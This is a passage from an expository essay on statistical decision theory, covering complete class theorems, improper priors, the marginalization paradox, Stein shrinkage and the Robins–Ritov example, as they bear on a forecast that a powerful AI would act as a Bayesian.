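For normal means under squared error, the method's condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Johnstone reports a criterion, due to Charles Stein and developed by Roger Farrell, by which a rule is undominated if and only if its excess average risk goes to zero for some sequence of weightings of the states. Each weighting must have a finite total, be confined to a bounded region and give a weight of at least 1 to the states within distance 1 of zero. Rescaling a weighting to a total of 1 makes it a proper prior with the same best rule. So in this problem every undominated rule is nearly Bayes in this demanding sense.

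### What still holds without bounds

Wald obtained a theorem for unbounded problems by relaxing the definition of a Bayes rule. A rule is *extended Bayes* if, for every ε > 0, there is a proper prior under which its average risk is within ε of the lowest possible. Reporting X qualifies because its excess risk under a normal prior is 1/(1 + v), which approaches zero as v grows. In Duanmu and Roy's version, the extended Bayes rules form an *essentially complete* class, meaning that for every rule outside the class, some rule inside it has no higher risk in any state. An admissible rule must then have the same risk in every state as some extended Bayes rule, so it is extended Bayes itself.

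The theorem allows unbounded states, but it requires a notion of closeness between rules that makes the set of all rules compact. It also requires that when a sequence of rules converges, the risk of the limit in each state is no higher than the risks leading up to it.

Another group of theorems, by Wald, Lucien Le Cam and Lawrence Brown, describes the estimates themselves. By Brown's version, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. There is a sequence of priors, each on finitely many states, whose Bayes estimates converge to the rule's estimate at almost every observation. The conditions are stricter:

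- The actions form a closed convex set in a finite-dimensional space.
- Every observation has a positive density in every state.
- The loss is strictly convex in the action (its graph curves upwards with no flat stretch) and grows without limit as the action goes to infinity. It also never jumps upwards at a limit.

Squared error meets the conditions on the loss, but a choice between two verdicts does not meet the first condition, because two points are not a convex set. In the normal problem, the Bayes estimates converge to the reading as v grows. If the reading is 10, the estimate is 9.9 for v = 99 and 9.99 for v = 999.

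In 1963 Jerome Sacks asked whether a single improper prior could replace the sequence of priors. It can for the normal mean, where equal weight on the whole line gives a normal posterior with mean X and variance 1, so reporting X is generalized Bayes. Sacks proved that every admissible estimator is generalized Bayes in a class of one-dimensional problems. Brown extended the result to normal means in any number of dimensions, and James Berger and Cidambi Srinivasan extended it to finite-dimensional *exponential families*. These are models whose densities have the form β(θ)exp(θ·x) relative to some fixed weighting of the observations. They include the normal distribution with known variance and, with a suitable choice of parameter, the Poisson and binomial distributions. The result for exponential families requires the loss to be continuous in the state and the action together, and strictly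 convex and unbounded in the action.

The converse of the generalized Bayes theorem is false, because a generalized Bayes rule can be dominated. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, recall an example in which the weight on θ is proportional to exp(aθ), where a is nonzero. Applying Bayes's theorem formally gives the estimate X + a. Its risk is 1 + a² in every state, which is a² more than the risk of reporting X.

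Brown's test for one-dimensional normal problems shows how fast the weight may grow. Let g(x) now be the total weight that an improper prior implies for the reading x. If the area under 1/g is finite in either tail, the resulting rule is inadmissible. If the area is infinite in both tails and the estimate stays within some fixed distance of the reading, the rule is admissible. Equal weights pass, as do weights that grow in proportion to the distance from zero, but weights that grow with the square of the distance fail.

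Priors that statisticians recommend can also lead to dominated rules. Duanmu and Roy consider n readings from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown. Harold Jeffreys's recipe for a prior that expresses ignorance leads to an estimate of the variance that divides the sum of squared deviations by n. A different improper prior leads to division by n − 1. Under their loss, which is based on relative entropy, dividing by n − 1 has lower risk in every state. The difference in risk is ln(n/(n − 1)) − 1/n, or about 0.19 for two readings and 0.005 for ten.

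Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié warn against blaming only the infinite total. The estimate X + a also minimizes posterior expected loss under a proper normal prior if we multiply the squared error by exp(θ²/2). Multiplying the loss by a positive function of the state does not change which rules dominate which, so X still dominates X + a. The proper prior does not prevent this because both rules now have infinite average risk, so comparing their averages cannot separate them.

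### A paradox of improper priors

An agent that reasons from an improper prior may also reach two different answers to the same question. Stone and Dawid published this *marginalization paradox* in 1972 and analysed it at length with Zidek in 1973. All three restate an example of it in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*

An instrument with an unknown scale measures two quantities, X and Y, each with an exponential distribution. The question is the ratio θ of the mean of Y to the mean of X. To have some numbers, suppose that θ is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The first statistician looks at both readings. Knowing nothing about the scale, this statistician puts equal weight on every positive value of an unknown rate φ, which is large when the readings tend to be small. With z = Y/X, the posterior probability of θ is then proportional to

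(prior probability of θ) × θ/(θ + z)³.

This depends on the data only through z. The second statistician sees only z. The distribution of z depends on θ but not on the scale, so no prior for the scale is necessary, and the posterior probability is proportional to

(prior probability of θ) × θ/(θ + z)².

If the two readings are equal, z is 1. The first statistician then gives θ = 1 a probability of 8/11, or 73%, and the second gives it 4/7, or 57%. They began with the same opinion about θ, and the first used only z. With a proper prior for the scale, this could not happen.

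A simulation would show which statistician to bet with. It would pick θ at random from 1 and 3, generate pairs of readings, and keep the cases in which z is close to 1. Whatever scale was used, θ would be 1 in about 57% of those cases. A ticket that pays $1 if θ is 1 would therefore be worth about 57 cents, but the first statistician would pay up to 73 cents for it. Stone and colleagues offered to accept "a large number of increasingly large, mutually agreed bets" against anyone who reasoned this way.

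Flattening a proper prior step by step shows what went wrong. If φ has an exponential prior with mean 1/λ, the posterior probability of θ is proportional to its prior probability times θ/[λ + x(θ + z)]³, where x is the reading of X. If we hold the readings fixed and let λ go to zero, the λ in the bracket disappears and we get the first statistician's answer. But a small λ makes high rates likely, and high rates produce small readings. The ratio x/λ has the same distribution for every λ, so the λ in the bracket never becomes negligible for the readings the agent should expect. So the first statistician's posterior is a limit for each fixed pair of readings, but it's a poor approximation on average, however flat the prior.

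The normal mean does not have this problem. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence from the posterior under a normal prior to the posterior under equal weights, averaged over the readings that the normal prior predicts, is ½ ln(1 + 1/v). This is about 0.005 for v = 99 and goes to zero as v grows.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that the difference between the two kinds of limit matters generally. If we cut an improper prior off outside larger and larger bounded regions, the posteriors converge to the formal posterior at every fixed observation, as long as the formal posterior is proper, so this convergence doesn't distinguish a safe improper prior from a dangerous one. Averaged convergence is a better test because it fails when the formal posterior has *strong inconsistency*, a fault that Stone described in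 1976. In its simplest form, some event's posterior probability, at every observation, exceeds its true probability in every state by at least a fixed amount. Their main theorem gives a positive lower bound on the average distance between such a posterior and the posterior from any proper prior.

Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, prove that strong inconsistency is equivalent to a Dutch book, here meaning a system of bets with a positive expected payoff for the gambler in every state. They find one against the prior that Jeffreys recommended for normal quantities with unknown correlations. With two such quantities and two past observations, their formulas imply that the Jeffreys prior gives a 50% probability that the next value of the first quantity will exceed, in absolute value, the square root of the sum of its squared past values. The true probability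 is about 29%, whatever the correlation is. A gambler who bets a dollar against this event at even odds gains 41 cents on average.

### Attempts to make room for infinite priors

The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley responded to the 1973 paper by retracting ideas in his own book. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2007), in *Bayes Theorem for Improper Priors*, quote his verdict that "impropriety must go", but they disagree and propose changing the axioms of probability instead. Their theory keeps the usual rules, except that the total probability need not be 1 and can be infinite. But it restricts *conditioning*, the step of revising probabilities in light of a known quantity. One may condition on a quantity only if its possible values can be divided into a sequence of sets that each have finite weight.

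*Improper Priors Are Not Improper* (Taraldsen and Lindqvist, 2010) illustrates this with a puzzle. Every pair (x, y) has equal weight, where x is 1 or 2 and y is any positive whole number. By symmetry, x = 1 seems to have probability 1/2. But the pairs with x = 2 can be split into two infinite lists, one with odd y and one with even y. With the x = 1 list, that makes three lists of the same kind, so by symmetry x = 1 now seems to have probability 1/3, although its list contains the same pairs as before. In the new theory, each list has infinite weight, and neither fraction is the probability that x = 1. The two fractions are conditional probabilities, 1/2 given the position in the original numbering and 1/3 given the position in the new one, so they do not conflict.

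*Conditional probability and improper priors* reaches the same theory by following Alfréd Rényi and taking conditional probabilities as basic. An infinite weighting is then just a compact way to record the probabilities conditional on each set of finite weight. *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* (2011) keeps the standard axioms, but uses an improper prior to describe an infinite random collection of parameters, each with its own data, rather than the one random parameter that a proper prior describes. If only finitely many data points fall in the region the statistician observes, the formal posterior is a genuine conditional probability.

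These writers agree that the marginalization paradox is not a contradiction, but they disagree about which statistician made the mistake. Taraldsen and Lindqvist say the second statistician's calculation is not valid under the first's prior, because that prior gives every value of θ infinite weight and so one cannot condition on θ. Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, faults the first statistician, who in effect cancels an infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction when moving from both readings to z alone. The betting argument supports Wallstrom's view, at least when the instrument has some definite scale.

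None of this work guarantees that a rule derived from an improper prior is undominated. The weighting exp(aθ) meets every requirement of Taraldsen and Lindqvist's theory and gives a proper posterior, normal with mean X + a, yet X dominates the resulting estimate. *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* acknowledges that a probability model for an improper prior does not guarantee coherence or admissibility. An agent can therefore use improper priors consistently and still follow a dominated rule. These results don't settle whether other extensions of probability do better, such as priors that add up only over finitely many pieces or that use infinitely small numbers.

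### When every option is dominated

The normal problem has an undominated rule that is not Bayes for any prior. In Duanmu and Roy's example, the agent picks a number above 0 and up to 1, and its loss equals that number. This problem has no undominated rule, or even an extended admissible one, because picking c/2 beats picking c by the fixed margin c/2.

Duanmu and Roy also give a condition that excludes such cases. It requires that, for each rule, the set of margins by which other rules beat it in every state includes its upper limit. When this holds, every rule that is not extended admissible is dominated by an extended admissible rule. The condition fails here because other choices beat c by every margin below c, but none beats it by c itself.

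In this problem, the forecast's difficulty is with premise 1, which requires a powerful AI to avoid dominated policies. Any choice the AI makes here is dominated. Premise 2 is true, but only because there are no undominated policies for it to apply to. The adviser in Demski's version of the argument could always suggest a better number, and the agent would never have a reason to refuse, but if it accepted every suggestion it would never choose. An agent that stops at 0.001 has made no mistake worth correcting, since no other choice could improve its result by more than 0.001.

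That defence requires the loss to be bounded below. Suppose instead that the agent names any number and receives that many dollars. Every choice is again dominated, but now there is no limit to how much better another choice can be. No choice is nearly best, and neither dominance nor expected utility gives guidance on where to stop.

### How much damage does this do to premise 2?

Premise 2 is literally false for unbounded unknowns, but a forecaster cares about behaviour, and an agent that reports X behaves almost exactly like some Bayesian. Normal priors do not quite show this, because the gap between X and vX/(1 + v) grows with the reading. A prior with heavier tails can keep the gap small at every reading. One example is the Cauchy prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(s² + θ²) for some scale s. By the formula for the posterior mean, the estimate differs from the reading by the posterior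 average of the slope of the log prior density. For the Cauchy prior, this slope is never larger than 1/s in size. With s = 1,000, the Bayesian's estimate is therefore within 0.001 of X at every possible reading, and its risk is below 1.0021 in every state, so no test with instruments of ordinary precision could tell the two agents apart.

The exception also disappears if the unknown has any bounds, however wide. If the agent knows that θ lies between −1,000 and 1,000, it can report the nearest bound whenever the reading falls outside that range. This always brings the estimate closer to the truth, so the new rule dominates reporting X. The states form a compact set, so every undominated rule is Bayes by the theorem for that case.

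The Bayesian description is less accurate as an account of what the agent believes. The approximating priors must spread out more and more to bring the estimate closer to X, so they contain less and less information about where θ is. The Cauchy prior with s = 1,000 gives only about 6% probability to the range from −100 to 100. In the limit, every bounded range has probability zero, which is impossible under a proper prior. This matters for showing that rational agents must have probabilistic beliefs, but much less for predicting what the agent will do.

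Being close to a Bayesian rule also doesn't make a rule sensible. In an example equivalent to one from Duanmu and Roy, a coin has an unknown chance of heads greater than zero, and the agent estimates that chance after one toss, with squared error as its loss. Always answering zero, even after heads, is undominated. A rule that dominated this one would also have to answer zero after tails, or it would do worse when the chance of heads is tiny. If it answered some c > 0 after heads, it would do worse whenever the true chance was below c/2. Always answering zero is not Bayes, because every proper prior leads to a positive estimate after heads. But it is very close to the rule of a Bayesian who is certain that the chance is one in a million and so gives that answer whatever the coin does.

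For problems like these, a forecaster can replace premise 2 with the claim that every undominated policy is Bayes or a limit of Bayes policies, and lose very little. This claim requires, among other conditions, a finite-dimensional set of actions and a strictly convex loss. A policy for an AI that chooses among separate actions over a long period might not meet these conditions.

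## What does Stein's result in three or more dimensions show?

Reporting the reading is undominated with one or two unknown means. With three or more, another rule dominates it, even if the quantities are unrelated. Stein (1956) proved this in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*. He had expected the opposite, and thanked two colleagues who "helped break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible".

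Suppose there are d quantities, such as the depth of a lake, the age of a tree and the weight of a parcel, in units that give every instrument an error variance of 1. The agent has one reading of each, with independent normal errors, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Let X be the list of readings and θ the list of true values, and write |X|² and |θ|² for the sums of their squares. Reporting X has a risk of d whatever θ is. The best-known rule that does better comes from James and Stein:

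(1 − (d − 2)/|X|²) · X.

This rule multiplies every reading by the same factor. If the squares of ten readings add up to 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6, so the agent reports 60% of each reading.

Shrinking helps because errors make the readings too large as a group. On average |X|² exceeds |θ|² by d, and Stein pointed out that an excess of about this size is nearly certain when d is large. With a hundred quantities and |θ|² = 100, |X|² will almost always lie between 150 and 250. An agent that reports the readings can then be practically sure that its answer is too far from zero.

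### The size of the gain

James and Stein found the risk of their rule by a long calculation. An identity that Stein published in the 1970s makes it short. For a normal reading Xᵢ with mean θᵢ and variance 1, and a well-behaved function h,

E[(Xᵢ − θᵢ) · h(X)] = E[∂h/∂Xᵢ].

This is integration by parts, since the slope of the normal density at x is −(x − θᵢ) times the density. Now write a rule as X + h(X), where h is a list of d corrections. Expanding the square and applying the identity to each correction gives

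risk = d + E[ |h|² + 2(∂h₁/∂X₁ + … + ∂h_d/∂X_d) ].

Take h = −cX/|X|² for some constant c. Then |h|² is c²/|X|². The derivative of Xᵢ/|X|² with respect to Xᵢ is 1/|X|² − 2Xᵢ²/|X|⁴, and these add up to (d − 2)/|X|². So for d of 3 or more,

risk = d − [2c(d − 2) − c²] · E[1/|X|²].

The bracket is positive when c is between 0 and 2(d − 2), and it is largest at c = d − 2, the value James and Stein chose. With that value, the risk is d − (d − 2)² · E[1/|X|²], which is below d for every θ.

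If all the true values are zero, the average of 1/|X|² is 1/(d − 2), so the risk is d − (d − 2) = 2, however many quantities there are. With ten quantities, reporting the readings has a risk of 10. For other true values, James and Stein showed that the average of 1/|X|² equals the average of 1/(d − 2 + 2K), where K has a Poisson distribution with mean |θ|²/2. The table gives the risks for d = 10. It also includes the *positive-part* version, which uses a factor of zero whenever the James–Stein factor would be negative, and the rule of always answering zero.

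| Sum of squared true values | Report the readings | James–Stein | Positive part | Always answer zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.21 | 6.11 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.94 | 9.94 | 1,000 |

When θ is far from zero, the gain is about (d − 2)²/|θ|², and Stein proved that no rule that treats all directions alike can improve on this rate. The agent can also shrink toward any list of guesses instead of zero, by subtracting the guesses from the readings, shrinking what is left and adding the guesses back. This rule still dominates X, but the gain is large only if the guesses are close to the true means. Stein concluded that every admissible estimate of three or more means involves an arbitrary choice, because the best rule that does not single out any point is to report the readings, and that rule is dominated.

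The gain can be large in practice. Efron and Morris applied Stein's rule and its generalizations to baseball averages, disease rates and a computer simulation, and each time the mean squared error was less than half that of the usual estimate. The result also does not depend closely on squared error or normal distributions. James and Stein proved a similar result for losses that grow more slowly than squared error, and stated one for uncorrelated errors that have finite fourth moments but need not be normal. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012) notes that Stein's original argument used only low-order moments of the errors.

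### One quantity can do much worse

The James–Stein rule lowers the total risk, but it can raise the risk for a single quantity. In a rough example from Stein, one of a hundred true values is 10 and the other 99 are zero. Then |X|² is about 200, and the rule roughly halves every reading. Its estimate of the first quantity is about 5, so the squared error there is about 25, compared with an average of 1 for the plain reading. The squared errors of the other 99 add up to about 25 instead of 99, so the total falls from 100 to about 50.

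Stein wrote that this concentration may be intolerable for some purposes. An agent that cares only about the first quantity gains nothing from the others, since no rule dominates the plain reading when there is only one unknown mean. Stein also thought that little or no improvement might be possible if the loss was the largest single error instead of the sum. Dominance here refers only to the total. If each of the hundred quantities mattered to a different person, switching to the James–Stein rule would make the first person worse off, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

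### Why the change comes at three

Stein's proof that nothing dominates X in two dimensions extends to a calculation that covers every dimension. Suppose some rule dominates X. If we average it over all rotations about the origin, we get a rule that treats all directions alike, and since squared error is convex, the new rule still dominates X. When the true values are θ, its average estimate is (1 − φ(t))θ, where t = |θ|² and φ(t) measures how much it shrinks. The information inequality, a standard lower bound on the variance of an estimate with a given bias, implies that its risk is at least

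d + tφ² − 2dφ − 4tφ′.

A dominating rule needs this to be no more than d at every t. If we write q(t) for t^(d/2) · φ(t), the requirement becomes

q′/q² ≥ ¼ · t^(−d/2)

wherever q is not zero. The left side is the slope of −1/q. The function q starts at zero and never falls, so once it is positive it stays positive. From any such point t₀ onwards, −1/q can rise by at most 1/q(t₀) in total. The integral of t^(−d/2) from t₀ to infinity must therefore be finite.

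For d = 1 the integrand is 1/√t and for d = 2 it is 1/t, and both integrals are infinite. So q must be zero everywhere, which makes the rule unbiased. Its risk is then at least d, so it can't dominate X. For d = 3 the integral from 1 to infinity is 2, and for d = 10 it is 1/4. Because these integrals are finite, the argument no longer rules out domination, and the James–Stein rule shows that domination is possible.

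Lawrence Brown found a much more general version in 1971, which Maruyama and Strawderman (2021), in *A Review of Brown 1971 (in)admissibility results under scale mixtures of Gaussian*, restate and partly re-prove. Take any prior, proper or improper, that is symmetric about the origin, and let m(t) be the total weight it implies for a list of readings with |X|² = t. If the integral of

1/(t^(d/2) · m(t))

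from 1 to infinity is finite, another rule dominates the resulting estimate. If the integral is infinite and the risk is bounded, the estimate is admissible. Equal weight everywhere makes m constant, which gives the integral of t^(−d/2) again. The test for one-dimensional problems, based on the area under 1/g, is a relative of this one.

Brown also connected the problem to random motion. Suppose a particle starts at distance 2 from the origin and moves at random, with no preferred direction. Its chance of reaching distance R before it returns to distance 1 is the integral of r^(1−d) from 1 to 2, divided by the same integral from 1 to R. Substituting t = r² turns this into the integral of t^(−d/2), up to a constant factor. In one or two dimensions, the integral from 1 to R grows without limit as R increases, so the chance of escape falls to zero and the particle is certain to return. In three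 dimensions, it has an even chance of never returning. Reporting the readings is admissible exactly when the particle is certain to return. For other priors, the particle drifts towards readings that have more weight under the prior.

### What the result refutes

Stein's result is another example of how limits of Bayes rules and generalized Bayes rules can be inadmissible. As in one dimension, X is both a limit of Bayes rules and the generalized Bayes rule for equal weight everywhere, which is the most familiar way to express having no opinion. Yet X is inadmissible when d is 3 or more. This does not contradict the complete class theorem, although people sometimes take it as a counterexample.

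Every admissible estimate of normal means is generalized Bayes, according to the complete class theorem for this problem (Brown's extension of Sacks's result). Stein's result concerns a dominated estimate, so it is not a counterexample to this theorem or to premise 2 of the forecast, that every undominated policy is Bayes. Premise 2 is still literally false for three or more means, because other rules are undominated without being Bayes. One is the estimate from the *harmonic prior*, which gives θ a weight of 1/|θ|^(d−2). For this prior, m(t) falls roughly in proportion to t^(1−d/2), so Brown's integrand behaves like 1/t and its integral is infinite, which makes the estimate admissible. The harmonic prior is improper, and no proper prior leads to the same estimate, because an estimate at every possible reading determines the prior up to a constant multiple.

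### Proper priors that beat the readings

With five or more quantities, some Bayesians with proper priors do better than X for every θ. William Strawderman found such priors in 1971. In a simple version for ten quantities, the agent assumes that all ten true values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and an unknown variance g. Its prior for g has density 1/(1 + g)², which gives g an even chance of being below 1. The readings carry information about g, so the agent shrinks them less when they are large.

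The general form replaces the density of g with one proportional to (1 + g)^a. A result in Maruyama and Strawderman's review shows that the estimate's risk never exceeds d if a is at least 1 − d/2 and below d/2 − 1. The prior is proper only if a is below −1, so both conditions can hold only if 1 − d/2 is less than −1, which requires d to be at least 5. The estimate then dominates X, because its risk is never above d and its average risk under its own prior is below d. The average must be below d because X is not Bayes for any proper prior.

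A similar pattern appears when the agent forecasts a second set of readings with a probability distribution instead of estimating the means. In *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation*, Brown, George and Xu (2008) measure the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast. Equal weight on all values of θ gives an admissible forecast with one or two quantities, but the harmonic prior does better with three or more, and Strawderman's proper priors do better with five or more. They also prove that every admissible forecast is generalized Bayes.

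Brown and colleagues explain the parallel with a formula in which the gain in forecasting is a weighted average of the gains in estimation at different levels of noise. For ten quantities whose true values are all zero, with the same noise in both sets of readings, the formula gives a forecasting risk of 0.69 for the harmonic prior and 3.47 for equal weights. Their estimation risks, 2 and 10, have the same one-to-five ratio.

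In Stein's example, an agent that tries to have no opinion about any of the quantities does worse than some other agents, including a Bayesian with a suitable proper prior.

### Rules that beat the James–Stein rule

The James–Stein rule is also dominated. If the squares of ten readings add up to 4, its factor is 1 − 8/4 = −1, and the agent reports each reading with its sign reversed. When all ten true values are zero, the factor is negative about 37% of the time. Baranchik showed in 1964 that the positive-part rule, which estimates every value as zero when the factor is negative, dominates the original. In the table, this change lowers the risk from 2 to 1.26 at the origin, but by only 0.10 when |θ|² is 10. James and Stein had thought it unlikely that any rule symmetric about the origin was appreciably better than theirs. They underestimated the possible improvement near the origin but were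 about right elsewhere.

The positive-part rule is also inadmissible, as Maruyama and Strawderman (2005) explain in *Necessary Conditions for Dominating the James-Stein Estimator*. A generalized Bayes estimate is a smooth function of the readings, because normal errors blur any sharp edges in the prior. The positive-part estimate has a kink where |X|² = d − 2, so it is not generalized Bayes, and by Brown's theorem it is not admissible.

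*Sensitivity of Minimaxity and Admissibility in the Estimation of a Positive Normal* (Maruyama and Iwasaki, 2005) gives a one-dimensional example showing that a smooth rule can still be inadmissible. An agent knows that a mean is positive, gives every positive value equal weight, and assumes that the reading has a variance of 1. If the true variance is σ², the agent's smooth estimate is admissible exactly when 1/σ² is a whole number. It is admissible for a variance of 1/2 or 1/3, but inadmissible for every value in between. Whether a rule is exactly admissible can therefore depend on details that hardly affect how well it performs.

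Brown's theorem implied that some rule dominates the positive-part rule, but did not identify one. Shao and Strawderman (1994) found the first explicit example in *Improving on the James-Stein Positive-Part Estimator*, thirty years after Baranchik's result. The usual way to prove that one rule dominates another is to show that the expression averaged in the first rule's risk formula is lower for every possible set of readings. Earlier work by Bock and Brown had implied that no improvement on the positive-part rule could pass that test.

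A simple calculation gives an upper limit on how much Shao and Strawderman's rule can improve on the positive-part rule. Suppose each of the d true values comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. A Bayesian who knows v has an average risk of dv/(1 + v). The James–Stein rule, which does not use v, has an average risk of (dv + 2)/(1 + v), which is 2/(1 + v) higher for any d. The positive-part rule's average risk is lower than the James–Stein rule's, and no rule can have a lower average risk than the Bayesian, so the average gain over the positive-part rule must be less than 2/(1 + v). With ten quantities and v = 9, the gain is less than 0.2, or about 2% of the James–Stein rule's average risk of 9.2. The limit is higher when v is smaller, so the calculation does not rule out larger gains there.

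Other rules dominate the James–Stein rule without introducing a kink. Kubokawa showed in 1991 that the estimate from the harmonic prior is one of them, and as of 2005 it was the only admissible rule known to dominate James–Stein. It does not dominate the positive-part rule, because its risk at the origin is 2 and the positive-part rule's is lower. Maruyama and Strawderman described the search for an admissible rule that dominates the positive-part rule as a long-standing open problem.

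*A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator* (Maruyama and Takemura, 2025) shows that adding 1 to |X|² in the James–Stein formula gives a rule that dominates the original. The new rule belongs to a family that Stein considered in 1956. *Improving the James–Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage* (Maruyama and Takemura, 2026) proposes dividing each reading by 1 + u + u² + … + uᵐ, where u = (d − 2)/|X|², and proves that this dominates the James–Stein rule if m is at least 0.95√(d − 2). For ten quantities, m = 3 is enough, and when |X|² is 4 the agent reports 1/15 of each reading. The original rule would reverse the signs of the readings, and the positive-part rule would report zero.

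### Separate decisions and their total

An agent that reports each reading as its estimate follows an undominated rule for each quantity on its own, but the combined rule is dominated when there are three or more quantities. Premise 1 of the forecast is that a powerful AI will not follow a dominated policy. This premise is about the AI's whole policy, so evidence that the AI handles each decision well on its own is not enough to establish it.

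When several unrelated problems each have finitely many states, observations and actions, combining undominated rules for them cannot produce a dominated rule. Each undominated rule is Bayes for some full-support prior. Multiplying these priors together, which treats the problems as independent, gives a full-support prior for all the problems at once. Under that prior, following the separate rules minimizes the total average loss, so nothing dominates the combination. This argument does not apply to Stein's example because "report the reading" is not Bayes for any proper prior.

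Decisions about the same unknown can conflict even in a simple finite problem, as in a Dutch book. An agent might pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it lands tails. Either purchase alone is undominated, since the agent might win 40 cents, but buying both loses 20 cents however the coin lands. Each purchase makes sense under some prior, but no single prior justifies both.

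An agent that acts over time may also have to decide about one quantity before it sees the next reading. Stein could not say whether reporting each reading as it arrives is admissible in this case. He suspected that if it is, this is only because a rule that dominates it must do no worse even when a malevolent nature picks the true values. He expected that some other scheme could reduce error a good deal when the true values are small and increase it only a little when they are large. Such a scheme would be better in practice, though it would not dominate reporting each reading.

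### Dominated rules that lose very little

A dominated rule can be far from the best possible rule or very close to it. With a thousand quantities whose true values have variance 1, reporting the readings has a risk of 1,000, the James–Stein rule has an average risk of 501, and the best possible average is 500. The first two rules are both dominated, but half of the loss from reporting the readings is avoidable, compared with about 0.2% of the loss from the James–Stein rule. Beran's *Stein Estimation in High Dimensions and the Bootstrap* similarly concludes that, for large d, the James–Stein and positive-part rules are approximately admissible on large balls around the point towards which they shrink, while reporting the readings is not.

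An undominated rule can also have much higher risk than a dominated one. Always answering zero is undominated, because no other rule has zero risk when every true value is zero. But in the last row of the table its risk is 1,000, a hundred times that of reporting the readings.

Stein recommended a rule that he thought was probably inadmissible. When there are many quantities to estimate, he suggested dividing them into groups and shrinking each group separately. For example, if fifty true values are 0 and another fifty are 3, applying the James–Stein rule to all hundred together gives a total risk of about 82, while applying it to each group separately gives a total of about 47. Stein thought it unlikely that the rule's inadmissibility would matter in practice.

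This weakens the case for premise 1 as an exact claim. Replacing the plain readings with the James–Stein rule improves an AI's performance much more than replacing the positive-part rule with something better. Training, competition or self-improvement might therefore remove the AI's more wasteful habits but stop at the positive-part rule, as statisticians did for thirty years. An observer could then tell that the agent was not a Bayesian, because with ten quantities it would report exactly zero whenever |X|² was 8 or less and something else otherwise, and no prior leads to that pattern. For large d, the agent would still perform almost as well as a Bayesian who knew how widely the true values were spread.

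## What goes wrong when the unknown is a whole function?

Every problem so far has had a finite list of unknown numbers. In a *nonparametric problem*, the unknown is a function or probability distribution that no fixed list of numbers describes. An example is the chance of recovery at every combination of age, weight and blood pressure. Such problems often violate the conditions of the complete class theorems. Bayes rules can also perform badly on them in practice, because a prior that looks harmless can lead to large errors, and sometimes more data make those errors worse.

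### The conditions that fail

The first property to fail is compactness. Consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose values also lie between 0 and 1, and let the k-th function alternate between 0 and 1 on 2ᵏ equal pieces. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of the interval, so no subsequence settles near a single function. In contrast, every sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that settles near a single number.

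Brown's theorem, by which every admissible estimate is a limit of Bayes estimates, also requires every state to have a density relative to one common reference measure, such as length on the real line. If the unknown can be any distribution on the real line, no usual reference measure works. The states then include the distribution that always yields c, for every number c, so the measure would have to give positive weight to every number, and the usual kinds of measure can do that for only countably many. The textbook form of Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by such a density, so it can't be used here.

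The same theorem requires every observation to have a positive density in every state. A distribution confined to numbers below 1/2 violates this condition. An agent certain of that distribution can respond to a reading of 0.7 in any way and still be Bayes, just as the agent certain of urn 1 could respond in any way to a yellow ball.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and much can still be proved without them. Duanmu and Roy's theorem for compact sets of states with continuous risks puts no limit on the number of dimensions. One way to make a set of functions compact is to limit how steep they may be, which excludes the rapidly alternating ones. Another is to loosen the definition of closeness, so that two functions are close if their averages over intervals are close. The alternating functions then approach the constant function 1/2, and the set of all functions with values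 from 0 to 1 is compact.

Fewer risks are continuous under the looser notion. For example, suppose the agent has to estimate the average of the squared function. That average is 1/2 for each alternating function but 1/4 for their limit, so the loss jumps at the limit. Some theorems avoid all such conditions, but they require a wider notion of prior.

### Paying to see the outcome

In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example of Bayesian methods having trouble with an unknown function. The version here is close to the one in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012). A health agency wants to know what share of a population has some condition. It draws 10,000 people at random and has a long list of facts about each, called covariates and written x. Testing is expensive, so the agency tests a person with covariates x with probability g(x). It chooses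 the function g itself and never sets it below 0.1. The unknown is f(x), the chance that a person with covariates x has the condition, and f could be any function. The share the agency wants to know is the average of f over the population.

A simple estimate, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, counts each positive result as 1/g(x) and everyone else as zero, then divides the total by 10,000. Someone who had a one in ten chance of being tested and tests positive therefore counts as ten people. The expected contribution of a person with covariates x is g(x) · f(x) · 1/g(x) = f(x), so the estimate is right on average whatever f is.

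The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.032. The square of a contribution is 1/g(x)² with probability g(x) · f(x) and zero otherwise, so its average is f(x)/g(x), which is at most 10. The variance of the estimate is therefore at most 10/10,000. Robins and Wasserman also give an interval that needs no approximation. With these numbers, it is the estimate plus or minus 0.136, and it contains the true share at least 95% of the time for every possible f.

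A Bayesian multiplies the prior for f by the likelihood, the probability of the data in each state. This probability is g(x) · f(x) for a person who tests positive, g(x) · (1 − f(x)) for one who tests negative, and 1 − g(x) for one without a test. The agency knows g, so the factors that contain g are the same for every f and cancel when the Bayesian rescales the posterior to sum to one. The posterior can therefore depend on the testing probabilities only if the prior for f does. Otherwise the Bayesian would give the same answer even if the agency had lost its record of g.

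### Why ignoring the probabilities is costly

Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, use two scenarios to prove that no rule of this kind can match the guarantee. Both scenarios have one covariate between 0 and 1, with its range divided into far more cells than there are people. g is 3/4 in one half of each cell and 1/4 in the other, with the order chosen at random. f is 5/8 everywhere in the first scenario and equals g in the second.

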